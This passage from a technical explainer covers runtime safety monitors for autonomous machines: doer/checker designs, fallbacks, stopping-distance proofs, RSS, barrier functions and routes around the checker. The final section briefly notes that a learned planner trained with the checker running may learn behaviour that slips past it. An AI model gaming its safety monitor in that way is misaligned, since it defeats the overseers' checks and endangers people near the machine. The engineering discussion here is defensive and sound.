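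The investigators do not explain why the rule existed. Littlewood and Rushby think a plausible reason was to avoid false trips, because a working fuel computer has more sensor data and can judge the fuel level more accurately. The AAIB recommended that the independent signal should always trigger a warning, and Airbus changed the wiring and the software to make this possible.

That change would have given the pilots 20 to 25 minutes' notice. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a better monitor would have checked how the fuel was distributed. While the centre tank has usable fuel, the system should keep the tank for engine 1 at or above about 17,200 kg. A checker could therefore test

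$$q_{\text{centre}} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_{\text{inner 1}} \ge 17{,}200\ \text{kg} - m$$

where $q$ is the usable fuel in a tank and $m$ is a margin for measurement error and slow valves. With a margin of 500 kg, the alarm would have come at about 19:56, seven and a half hours before the engine stopped. False alarms also seem unlikely, because a full centre tank beside a draining inner tank isn't a normal state at any stage of the flight. A low tank, on the other hand, can simply mean that the flight is nearly over.

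The A340 already had warnings about failed transfers, but the master fuel computer generated all of them. The only independent monitor measured the fuel level. A separate monitor for fuel distribution would have helped only if the warning computers had acted on its alarm regardless of the fuel computers' state.

Littlewood and Rushby use the word "fidelity" for how well a monitored property matches the event it is meant to detect. Proving the checker's code correct does not improve fidelity. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, for example, a correctly working monitor classified data from a real stall as faulty. Fidelity can also vary between situations, so they treat it as a matter of reliability, to be weighed in the safety case alongside the consequences of each kind of error.

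### Deriving the rules with SMOF

Once the property is known, engineers must still decide what the checker should do and when. According to *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a summary from the French research laboratory LAAS, engineers have typically written these rules ad hoc, and existing monitors offered few interventions besides permanently cutting the power. LAAS's Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) derives the rules systematically. The team has applied it to a Kuka manufacturing robot, a Kuhn robot that feeds livestock, and an airport robot from the French company Sterela.

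The Sterela robot drives along runways at night and measures the brightness of the lights. The analysts combined each step of its mission with guide words such as "no" and "other than". For instance, combining "load the map" with "other than" gives the case in which the operator loads the wrong map and the robot drives into a prohibited area. The analysts recommended marking prohibited areas physically, so that the robot could detect them even with the wrong map.

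This produced 1,623 possible deviations. The analysts interpreted 226 of them and found that 97 had some severity. They grouped these into ten hazards. The monitor became responsible for four: dangerous speed, entering a prohibited area, hitting an obstacle, and being unable to clear the runway for an emergency landing. Operating rules dealt with five others, and the robot's mechanical structure dealt with the last.

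The original plan for the runway hazard was for the robot to drive itself off the runway, but that would have required highly trustworthy navigation, battery and motors. The analysts instead required that the robot's location be known at all times, so that an operator could fetch it. A monitor could handle this requirement.

In SMOF, each property is an invariant, a logical condition that must never become false. SMOF divides the machine's states into three groups. Catastrophic states violate the invariant, warning states can lead to a catastrophic state in one step, and the rest are safe. If the delivery vehicle had a speed limit of 12 m/s and a 1 m/s margin, it would be in a safe state below 11 m/s, a warning state from 11 m/s to just below 12 m/s, and a catastrophic state at 12 m/s or above.

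The engineers also describe each intervention by its effect and the conditions under which it works. Braking stops the speed from rising, but in the model this holds only if the vehicle has just entered the warning range. If it had been there for longer, its speed might already be 11.99 m/s, and the brakes would act too late.

A search program then looks for a set of interventions, one or more for each warning state, that satisfies two requirements. In the notation of temporal logic, they are

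$$AG\,\neg\,\text{catastrophic} \qquad \text{and} \qquad AG\,EF\,s \ \text{ for every non-catastrophic state } s$$

The first requirement is that no possible sequence of events leads to a catastrophe. The second, which is SMOF's measure of permissiveness, is that the machine can still get from any state it can reach to every other non-catastrophic state. Without the second requirement, the program could solve the speed problem by keeping the brakes on forever. For the delivery vehicle, the solution is to brake on entering the warning range and release the brakes afterwards.

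Sometimes no solution exists. For example, an emergency stop that only a technician can reset fails the permissiveness requirement because the vehicle can't move again on its own. The engineers can then add a sensor or a gentler intervention, or accept a weaker requirement. LAAS reports that the default permissiveness requirement is very demanding and is often the reason no solution exists, so users can write their own requirement to fit their application.

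The lists of rules stay fairly short. *SMOF* (Masson, 2016) reports 100 hazard-analysis entries with some severity for a Kuka mobile robot with an arm, and 13 resulting invariants. But SMOF solves each invariant separately, so engineers must check afterwards that the rules are compatible. For example, a car might have one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to accelerate when it is too close to the car behind. If it is too close to both, it has no safe response.

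### States that nobody can classify

SMOF's models put every state into one of the three groups. Philip Koopman, one of the engineers behind the doer/checker patent, allows for states that the designers can't classify. They write several partial specifications, each with a safe envelope $S_i$, inside which that specification guarantees safety, and an unsafe envelope $U_i$. The vehicle may drive with full autonomy only in the intersection of the safe envelopes, and it must take a failsafe action anywhere in the union of the unsafe ones:

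$$S = \bigcap_i S_i \qquad\qquad U = \bigcup_i U_i$$

There can be a gap between $S$ and $U$. Suppose the delivery vehicle reaches an alley that would leave 10 cm on each side, and its distance sensor is accurate to 15 cm. The checker can establish neither that the vehicle will fit nor that it will scrape the wall. A state in this gap is different from a warning state in SMOF, which is known to be safe for the moment.

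Koopman assigns the gap to human supervision. A vehicle with no supervisor has to treat the gap as unsafe and stay out of the alley. Developers can shrink the gap over time by writing more detailed envelopes, but these usually make the checker more complex. It seems sensible to start with small, simple envelopes and enlarge them only where the lost performance matters.

### The coverage rule

ASTM F3269, the aviation standard for bounding complex functions, has a rule for checking whether envelopes and fallbacks are sufficient. In the draft second edition, as described by Nagarajan and colleagues, designers first define the range of conditions in which they want the doer to operate, using dimensions such as speed, control authority or sensor range. Every point in that range needs a monitor that can detect the doer's misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. Where either is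 missing, designers must develop it or disallow operation at that point.

The delivery vehicle's fallback depends on the brakes slowing it by at least 4 m/s², which they cannot do on ice. The monitor may still detect obstacles reliably, but the vehicle has no valid fallback at its usual speed, so the designers must either develop one for ice or ban the vehicle from icy roads. If they ban it, a temperature sensor, a dispatcher with a checklist, or some other mechanism has to enforce the ban, and the safety case has to include evidence that the enforcement works.

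Restricting where a machine operates can also make a crude fallback acceptable. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft that fly over unpopulated land. The monitor checks whether the aircraft has left its permitted area, and the fallback terminates the flight, which would be unacceptable over a city.

If the checker does not cover a hazard and the designers allow operation anyway, the doer becomes safety-critical again. Suppose the doer is a planner and the checker tests only for obstacles ahead. A planner fault could steer the vehicle across the centre line while the oncoming lane was empty, and the checker would pass the command. By the time an oncoming car came into range, braking might not prevent a collision. Only the planner could protect against this hazard, so it would need the assurance level that a head-on collision calls for, however well the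 checker was built. Designers can look for such gaps by imagining a doer that is trying to cause harm.

### A coverage table for the delivery vehicle

For five of the delivery vehicle's hazards, the result might look like this.

| Hazard | Condition the checker tests | Fallback | Can a simple checker express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | The vehicle can stop within the clear distance ahead | Brake | Yes, if it treats all objects alike |
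| Excessive speed | Speed is below a fixed cap | Brake | Yes for a cap, no for "adequate" speed |
| Tipping | $v^2/r$ is below 3.3 m/s² | Slow down without turning more sharply | Yes, for the worst permitted load |
| Leaving the lane | Distance to the edge of a surveyed corridor is above a margin | Brake and steer back | Only with a trusted position |
| Blocking an ambulance | None | None | No |

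The speed cap is the easiest condition to test, but it is a crude measure of safety. Driving at 10 m/s may be fine on an empty road but reckless outside a school as classes let out. *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a finer approach that derives the safety rules from a hazard analysis of the vehicle's operating mode and surroundings. The checker must then reliably detect each additional condition that the rules distinguish.

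The checker for lane keeping compares distances, using a position that must not come from the planner's own lane-detection network. Braking alone is an inadequate fallback because a vehicle that brakes in a straight line on a bend can leave the lane before it stops. Following the F3269 rule exposes this mistake because the rule requires a fallback as well as a monitor.

A simple checker cannot represent the ambulance hazard. It would have to recognise the ambulance, predict its route and decide how to let it through, perhaps by moving onto a pavement where the vehicle is normally forbidden to drive. That planning problem is about as hard as the doer's. The usual fallback of braking for an obstacle can even cause the hazard by stopping the vehicle in the ambulance's way.

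The designers still have to address this hazard in the safety case. They could have a remote operator move the vehicle, keep it off roads near hospitals, or develop the part of the planner that handles emergency vehicles to a higher standard. They could also argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Leaving the hazard's row out of the table would be worse than any of these, because a reader would assume the checker covered it.

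### Robots driven by foundation models

Engineers increasingly use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, to interpret scenes and plan actions in vehicles and robots. These models let a robot accept many more tasks, and each new task can bring hazards that nobody has written down. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for such machines in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They observe that safety requirements concern objects, the relations between them and how these change over time, whereas a network works with pixels and internal features. They therefore want the system to build an explicit description of its surroundings, such as a map of labelled objects, to which engineers can attach formal rules.

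How much a checker helps depends on the rule it must enforce. For a household robot clearing a table, checking "Keep the gripper force below 20 newtons" requires only a force sensor. "Never hold a knife within a metre of a child" is just as easy to write, but the checker can apply it only if some trusted component recognises knives and children. "Do not throw away anything valuable" is harder still, because no sensor measures value, and a receipt that is rubbish to one person may be important to another.

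For rules like the one about knives, Zheng and colleagues propose a contract between the neural network and the components that use its output. The contract states the conditions under which the network should be reliable, such as sensor quality and response time, and what its output should include. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", the network should give the evidence, the uncertainty, and the place and time to which the label applies. When the conditions don't hold, it should report "unknown". A checker could then treat the object like any other state in Koopman's gap, by keeping its distance or asking for help.

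The contract doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between physical observations and symbolic concepts is often incomplete in open environments, and that better perception alone can't remove the uncertainty. A robot that confidently labels a toddler as a doll would follow the knife rule as written but violate its purpose.

They also suggest using foundation models to draft the specifications, for example by extracting requirements from documents and pointing out missing assumptions. They would treat the drafts as untrusted, check that they are consistent and traceable to the system's requirements, and compare them with its observed behaviour. Those checks can catch a badly written rule but offer much less protection against a hazard that neither the model nor the engineers thought of. A careful team can hope to list most of the important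 hazards in advance for a delivery vehicle on fixed routes, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a robot that accepts any spoken instruction. For now, the more credible safety cases will therefore probably be for robots with a restricted set of tasks.

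## Designing the fallback and computing when to switch

A condition such as "the vehicle can stop within the clear distance ahead" assumes that the fallback is braking. A vehicle that swerves instead could sometimes drive closer to an obstacle before switching, while one that relies on a person to take over would have to switch much earlier. Designers therefore choose the fallback first and then calculate the latest moment at which it would still work.

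### Choosing a fallback

A fallback should bring the machine to a state it can stay in indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues call a set of such states a backup set. The simplest such state is a standstill, which the delivery vehicle can reach by braking. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could steer to the side of the road before stopping, and that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site.

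A drone that holds position as its fallback has to keep correcting for the wind while its battery runs down, so hovering is safe only for a limited time. A second fallback, such as landing, has to follow.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop safely in the air because it needs airspeed for lift, so its backup set has to be a path that it can repeat, such as a circle in clear airspace. For a group of aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues propose circles that do not intersect, which give people time to intervene. A circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, but Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft that uses no fuel because it can coast around another one on an ellipse without firing its thrusters.

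Stopping on a motorway can be dangerous. A following driver who is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. If fog or the crest of a hill hides the stationary car until the driver is closer than that, the fallback's stop causes a new collision. A motorway fallback therefore has to drive to the hard shoulder or an exit, which requires steering, a trusted lane position and a view of the traffic alongside. Before the car enters a tunnel with no shoulder, the checker should confirm that the fallback could drive all the way through.

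Another option is to store an escape path in advance. While everything is working, the system computes the path, checks it and keeps it in the assured part of the system, where it remains available if the planner crashes. But a path that was clear two seconds ago is still safe only if the check allowed for everything other road users could have done since.

The fallback can also be a simpler controller that carries on with the task. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and then return control, from reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the job at lower performance. The older control laws on the Boeing 777 are reversionary. A reversionary controller suits an aircraft hours from the nearest runway, but it takes a lot of work to develop because engineers have to verify it for everything that could happen before landing.

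Handing over to a person is rarely enough by itself. If a remote operator needs 10 s to understand the scene, the delivery vehicle, moving at 10 m/s, travels 100 m before the operator can act. Something else has to keep it safe until then, and the operator may never answer. It is usually better to stop the vehicle first and then call the operator, who can decide how to get it moving again.

### The recoverable set and its proof

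The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. Let $C_A$ be the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, and let $u_b$ again be the fallback's command. The model $F(x, u, w)$ that predicts the next state now also takes account of a disturbance $w$, such as a gust of wind. $W$ is the set of all disturbances that the designers allow for. The recoverable set is then

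$$R = \{\, x : \text{running } u_b \text{ from } x \text{ keeps every state in } C_A, \text{ whatever disturbances from } W \text{ occur} \,\}$$

The control rule is the same as before, except that the checker accepts the doer's command $u$ only if $F(x, u, w)$ is in $R$ for every $w$ in $W$. If the machine starts in $R$, it always stays in $R$ and therefore in $C_A$.

The proof is the induction already given for $C_S$, and only the case of a rejected command needs more explanation. After a rejection, the fallback acts for one step. Since the machine was in $R$, the fallback's whole path from that state stays in $C_A$. The path from the next state is the rest of that path, so it also stays in $C_A$, which means the next state is in $R$.

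The checker can test for membership in any subset of $R$ instead of $R$ itself, and the proof still holds. Using a smaller set makes the checker less permissive, but the proof fails if the set includes anything outside $R$, so every approximation must lie entirely inside $R$.

$R$ depends on both the machine and the fallback. Stronger brakes and better escape manoeuvres both enlarge it. The largest set that any controller could achieve is called the viability kernel. In any state of $C_A$ outside the kernel, an accident is inevitable.

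The guarantee also depends on $W$. If a gust stronger than any in $W$ pushes the machine out of $R$, the proof no longer applies. Hobbs and colleagues recommend leaving a buffer inside the boundary and choosing a fallback that pulls the machine back towards the safe region if it ends up slightly outside.

### Stopping the delivery vehicle

For the delivery vehicle, the boundary of $R$ is a stopping distance. With its usual speed $v$ = 10 m/s, brake delay $\tau$ = 0.3 s and braking rate $b$ = 4 m/s², and no change of speed during the delay, it needs

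$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 \text{ m}$$

The checker runs only once every 0.1 s, and the vehicle covers a metre between checks. To start braking at least 15.5 m from the obstacle, the checker has to send the brake command at the first check where the obstacle is less than 16.5 m away.

This still assumes that the planner holds a steady speed. An untrusted planner might accelerate at $a$ = 2 m/s² during that cycle, and the motor might keep pushing until the brakes act. Over the full $T$ = 0.4 s, the vehicle would speed up to 10.8 m/s, and the distance would be

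$$d = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b} = 4 + 0.16 + 14.58 \approx 18.7 \text{ m}$$

Most of the extra 2.2 m comes from the last term, since braking distance grows with the square of speed.

On a wet road the brakes are weaker. If they could manage only 2 m/s², the braking part of each distance would double.

| What happens before the brakes act | Dry, 4 m/s² | Wet, 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
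| 0.3 s at constant speed | 15.5 m | 28.0 m |
| 0.4 s at constant speed | 16.5 m | 29.0 m |
| 0.4 s accelerating at 2 m/s² | 18.7 m | 33.3 m |

A checker that kept using the dry-road figure on a wet road would intervene at 18.7 m, and in the worst case the vehicle would still be moving at 7.6 m/s when it reached the obstacle. The designers could always assume a wet road, but then the checker would intervene earlier than necessary on dry ones. Or they could lower the vehicle's speed on wet roads, since at 7.1 m/s it needs the same 18.7 m there as at 10 m/s on a dry road. This second option requires a reliable way to detect that the road is wet.

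In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer write the same rule in a logic that lets a computer check the proof, and they add an unknown disturbance of up to $\delta$. It can increase acceleration and reduce braking, so $a$ becomes $a + \delta$ and $b$ becomes $b - \delta$. A 5% downhill slope gives a $\delta$ of about 0.5 m/s², which raises the dry-road distance from 18.7 m to 21.5 m. In their model, the car may brake at any time but may accelerate only if it passes this test.

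### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

An obstacle that is driving away leaves a car more room to stop than a stationary one. Researchers at Mobileye and Intel worked out how much in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for automated driving. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, presents each rule as a condition that the car can check immediately, paired with a "proper response" that avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition holds. In a doer/checker architecture, the checker tests the condition and the fallback carries out the response.

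The best-known rule concerns one car following another in a single lane. The gap between them must be greater than

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\max}$ during the response time and then brakes at $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. If the obstacle is stationary, $v_f$ is zero, and the delivery vehicle's values give the same 18.7 m as before.

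Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 s for $\rho$, 2 m/s² for $a_{\max}$, 4 m/s² for $b_{\min}$ and 8 m/s² for $b_{\max}$. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, the required gap is 10.9 m. If the front car is stationary, the gap is 17.1 m. The 6.25 m difference is the distance the moving front car needs to stop.

In the proof's worst case, the rear car accelerates until its response begins, and the front car brakes as hard as it can. Because the front car slows more sharply, once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, and the formula covers both moments.

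This argument fails if $b_{\min}$ is larger than $b_{\max}$. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Each needs 25 m to stop, so with no response time the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car would gain 8.3 m on the front car before their speeds matched, so the two would collide. An engineer who fits better brakes to a robot therefore can't simply enter the new figure for $b_{\min}$.

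RSS also relies on assumptions about other people. If the front car hits a parked lorry and stops dead, the 6.25 m allowance disappears. The rear car, 10.9 m behind, would then have to brake at about 7.2 m/s² to avoid it. That might be possible, because $b_{\min}$ represents comfortable braking and the car can brake harder, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. RSS separates situations a car must handle from those that would be someone else's fault, which helps to settle liability, but a safety case still has to count accidents that are someone else's fault.

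Each RSS rule covers one driving situation and needs its own proof. Hasuo acknowledges that the number of situations is huge and suggests using whatever rules exist and leaving the other situations to the doer. The coverage rule in ASTM F3269 would then require full assurance of the doer in those situations.

### Four ways to compute the condition

Most machines have no such neat formula. Engineers then have four main methods, which divide the work differently between design time and operation.

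| Method | Work before operation | Work in each cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov region | Find a suitable energy-like function | Evaluate one expression |
| Reachable sets | Up to hours of computation | A lookup, or a set calculation |
| Control barrier function | Find a barrier that the actuators can always respect | Solve a small optimisation problem |
| Online simulation | Define a backup set | Simulate the whole fallback |

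**Lyapunov regions** suit a fallback that steers the machine towards a stable point, such as a pendulum balanced upright. A Lyapunov function $V(x)$ behaves like energy in a system with friction. It is zero at the stable point, positive everywhere else, and falls whenever the fallback is in control. If every state with $V(x) \le c$ lies in $C_A$, the fallback can never leave that region, because doing so would require $V$ to rise. The checker therefore tests whether

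$$V(x') = x'^{\mathsf T} P x' \le c$$

where $x'$ is the predicted next state, measured from the stable point, and $P$ is a matrix that the engineers compute in advance.

This takes only a few multiplications, but the region is an ellipse, and recoverable sets are rarely elliptical. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring, whose position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$ must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is $V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2$ with $c = 1$, and its ellipse covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some of the remaining states are unrecoverable, but the checker also rejects states that would return safely, such as a weight at rest at 0.95.

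**Reachable sets** can follow a more complicated boundary. Instead of predicting one future state, the engineers compute every state that the machine could reach under the fallback, given the uncertainties. If $\text{Reach}(t; x')$ is that set after time $t$ and $C_b$ is the backup set, the test is

$$\text{Reach}(t; x') \subseteq C_A \ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \qquad \text{Reach}(T; x') \subseteq C_b$$

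For example, if the delivery vehicle's brakes might slow it at 4 to 6 m/s², the vehicle could stop anywhere from 11.3 to 15.5 m ahead, and that whole interval has to be clear.

Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so programs enclose them in simpler shapes. Each step of the prediction adds a little extra, and over a long prediction the set can grow too large to be useful. Computation time varies enormously. For seven robots with simple linear motion, Mehmood and colleagues predicted the sets for one manoeuvre in about 2 ms. Mapping a whole recoverable region takes longer. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) took about 100 minutes on a laptop to map the region for each fallback of a two-wheeled robot, although the model had only two state variables. Once such a map exists, checking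 a state against it is fast.

**Control barrier functions** provide the safety constraint for a correcting filter. A barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires

$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Well inside the set, $h$ may fall quickly. The closer the machine gets to the edge, the more slowly $h$ may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

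For the delivery vehicle, ignoring the brake delay, a suitable barrier is the gap minus the braking distance, $h = g - v^2/2b$. Working out $\dot h$ gives a limit on the acceleration:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 10 m/s with $\gamma$ = 1 per second, the planner may accelerate at 2 m/s² when the gap is 27.5 m. At 22.5 m it may only hold its speed, at 17.5 m it must brake at 2 m/s², and at 12.5 m it must brake at the full 4 m/s². Raising $\gamma$ to 4 per second would let the planner accelerate at 2 m/s² until the gap was 16.25 m, so the filter would intervene later and more abruptly, going from allowing that acceleration to requiring full braking within 3.75 m.

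Finding a valid $h$ is the hard part. The gap alone would not work, because its rate of change depends on speed, which the vehicle cannot change instantly, so the filter would have no command to correct. The actuators must also be able to satisfy the constraint from every state in the set. If the road is wetter than the model assumes, this may be impossible, so Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a fallback controller for that case.

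**Online simulation** checks each command without mapping the safe set. In each cycle, the checker simulates one step of the doer's command followed by the fallback, and accepts the command if the simulated path stays in $C_A$ and ends in the backup set. Only the backup set, which can be small, needs a proof in advance. When the surroundings change, the checker just simulates with the new data.

Mehmood and colleagues go further in black-box Simplex, where even the fallback is untrusted. Each cycle has four steps.

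1. The doer proposes a command.
2. A backup planner extends it into a sequence of commands that should end somewhere permanently safe.
3. The checker simulates the sequence.
4. If the sequence is safe, the checker stores it and sends its first command to the actuators. If it isn't, or the simulation takes too long, the checker discards it and sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

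The stored sequence is always safe to follow from the current state, since the machine has either been following it or has replaced it with another that passed the check. The designers have to provide the first safe sequence, such as staying at rest.

Mehmood and colleagues tested black-box Simplex on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The backup planner used neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-box Simplex, set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while black-box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and fly straighter.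 With 15 aircraft under black-box Simplex, the aircraft fell into a roundabout pattern that nobody had programmed and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a 30-second prediction for 15 aircraft on one processor would take about 8 seconds. The system chose new commands every 2 seconds. The system stays safe when a prediction is late, but the aircraft keep following old plans. This checker also contains a flight simulator, so there is more to verify than in a checker that compares two distances. Because the stored commands do not correct for errors along the way, uncertainty about the aircraft's position grows with the length of the plan.

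### Giving control back to the doer

The induction proof allows control to return to the doer as soon as its command passes the test, and the machine stays safe however often control switches, but there are practical reasons to wait. Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner is holding 10 m/s when the checker steps in, 18.7 m from a parked van. By the time the vehicle has slowed to about 4.9 m/s, the gap again exceeds the distance it needs. If the planner regains control then and still commands acceleration, the checker will override it almost at once, and the vehicle will lurch towards the van.

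Requiring a larger margin for release than for intervention, which engineers call hysteresis, reduces this problem. If release required a gap 25% larger than the stopping distance, the vehicle would slow to about 3.4 m/s before release. The lurches would be less frequent, but a planner that keeps planning a path into the van would still cause them. After several interventions in a row, it is better for the vehicle to stop and ask for help. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a release condition can also be a fixed time, a particular state of the machine, or a human operator's decision.

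Frequent switching can also cause instability. Two controllers that are each stable can produce growing oscillations if the system alternates between them at the wrong moments. The checker would keep these oscillations inside the safe set, but the machine might never finish its task. One remedy is to require each controller to stay in charge for a minimum time.

Hobbs and colleagues write that correcting filters eliminate chatter, but Jäger and colleagues count chatter among the filters' drawbacks, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both can be right, since the filter's output is smooth if its inputs are smooth, but real sensor readings aren't smooth.

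### Using several fallbacks

If a system has more than one fallback, the doer can keep control as long as at least one of them would work. The recoverable set is then the union of the fallbacks' individual sets, and the proof still holds if the switch selects a fallback whose own set contains the current state.

Separate fallbacks for separate hazards are harder to combine. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical threat first, so it might avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. A single fallback that considers both threats can find a better manoeuvre, but costs much more to develop.

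Jäger and colleagues built a checker with two fallbacks for a robot that has to stay within 1 m of a path, for example when delivering parcels along a pavement. Both fallbacks steer towards a point further along the path. The 1 m/s fallback can recover from more situations, but the 1.5 m/s fallback usually recovers sooner. The team computed a recoverable set for each fallback and each range of path curvature. While the robot is driving, the checker looks up the curvature ahead and intersects the sets that apply, so the restrictions for sharp bends don't apply on gentle stretches. The robot can start recovering with the slower fallback and then switch to the faster one.

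In an idealised simulation, the team reversed the doer's steering for three seconds in each run. The robot stayed within 1 m in all 1,000 runs of each version. The checker was slightly more permissive with both fallbacks available, letting the robot stray 0.44 m on average before stepping in, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower fallback and 0.39 m with only the faster one.

In the idealised simulation, predicting one control period (0.05 s) ahead was enough. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 m. Predicting 0.5 s ahead kept it within the limit when it had only one fallback, but with two, it broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. The team traced these failures to the robot switching directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Only a prediction of 0.75 s was safe in every test, with a largest deviation of 0.68 m.

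The proof assumed a robot that responds instantly and whose wheels never slip. Omitting the delivery vehicle's 0.3 s brake delay would be the same kind of mistake, and would underestimate its stopping distance by 3 m. Jäger and colleagues found the longer prediction time by experiment, so the real robot's safety rests on those tests rather than on the proof. They suggest adding slip and actuator delay to the model. In a final test, the robot followed an urban track under a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, with a prediction time of 0.6 s. It stayed within 0.42 m of the path and needed about one brief intervention per run, but there were only three runs. The checker took 0.03 ms per decision on average and 4.1 ms at worst, well within the 50 ms control period.

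Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, add a deadline. Their method designs fallbacks that have to bring the machine back to its normal operating region within a set time. It converts the deadline into the fraction $\alpha$ by which a Lyapunov function must shrink at each control step:

$$\alpha \ge 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{in}}}{r_{\text{out}}}\right)^{2/k}$$

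Here $r_{\text{out}}$ is the distance from the target state to the farthest point of the safe region, $r_{\text{in}}$ is the distance to the nearest edge of the normal region, and $k$ is the number of steps allowed. If $r_{\text{out}}$ is four times $r_{\text{in}}$ and each step takes 20 ms, a deadline of 2.5 s requires the function to shrink by 2.2% per step, and a deadline of 1 s requires 5.4%. An optimisation program then searches for the controller with the largest region that meets this rate, and the edge of that region is the barrier.

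The formula is exact only if the function's regions are circular. If they are long, thin ellipses, $V$ can shrink on schedule while the machine is still too far from its target, so engineers should check the recovery time separately.

The program produces several fallbacks that run at different rates, from every 20 ms to every 300 ms, so that a busy processor can use a slower one when the machine is in less danger. Once active, each fallback stays in charge for at least two steps, which prevents rapid switching. For an aircraft's pitch control, the method found five usable rates with a 1 s recovery deadline and nine with a 2.5 s deadline. For an inverted pendulum, it found eight rates with a 2.5 s deadline and three with 2 s, but with 1 s the recoverable regions were too small to use. Requiring faster recovery may therefore mean switching to the fallback earlier. All the trajectories Adhikary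 and Dey plotted returned to the normal region in time, but they came from simulations of simplified linear models, without the slip and delays that made the one-step prediction fail on Jäger and colleagues' robot.

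## Closing the routes around the checker

A well-calculated stopping distance protects the delivery vehicle only if all of its planner's commands to the motor and brakes go through the checker. A bypass is any route by which an unsafe command from the doer reaches the actuators despite the checker. Some bypasses are physical, such as a second cable to the motor controller. Others come from decisions that nobody thought of as safety decisions, such as letting the planner update the checker's settings.

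*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) suggests a way to find routes around the checker. Engineers assume that the doer knows every detail of the design and tries to compromise safety in the worst way possible, then ask whether it could succeed. The doer here means everything that the designers have labelled as not safety-related, including sensors and actuators as well as software. If the doer could compromise safety, it is safety-critical, and engineers must build it to that standard.

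Assuming that a planner is malicious is useful, even though it has no such intentions, because nobody can list all the ways in which complex software might go wrong. A design that withstands the worst possible output also withstands every accidental one. The doer/checker patent by Koopman and colleagues likewise allows its planners to fail in any way, "even maliciously".

Koopman, Kane and Black require strong evidence before relaxing this requirement on the grounds that a random fault is very unlikely to produce the exact series of actions a saboteur would choose. Such evidence is hard to find for a doer that nobody could verify in the first place. Learned planners also call for caution. If developers train a planner with the checker running and reward it for finishing routes quickly, training may favour any behaviour that gets past the checker, including behaviour that no random fault would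 produce. An attacker who takes over the planner's computer could also choose harmful actions deliberately.

### The command-override anti-pattern

An anti-pattern is a common design that looks reasonable but doesn't work. In the command-override anti-pattern, the doer can overrule the checker. Both are therefore safety-critical, although the designers believe that only the checker is.

In the usual doer/checker architecture, an autonomy layer drives the vehicle and a safety layer, developed to a recognised safety standard, can stop it. The autonomy layer tests itself and sends the safety layer a heartbeat. As long as the tests pass and the heartbeat continues, the autonomy layer's commands take priority. If a test fails or the heartbeat stops, the safety layer stops the vehicle. The engineers then claim in the safety case that no malfunction of the autonomy layer can cause an accident.

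This claim requires the autonomy layer to be fail-silent, meaning that it stops sending commands whenever it malfunctions. Heartbeats can't guarantee that. On many computers, a timer interrupts the processor at fixed intervals to run a short routine that sends the heartbeat, and this can continue after most of the autonomy software has crashed. Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when its planner freezes, and the last command, an acceleration of 1 m/s², stays in force. Three seconds later, the vehicle has travelled 34.5 m and reached 13 m/s, and every heartbeat has arrived on time. If the planner sent the heartbeat itself at the end of each calculation, the safety layer would detect the freeze, but it still wouldn't detect a wrong answer.

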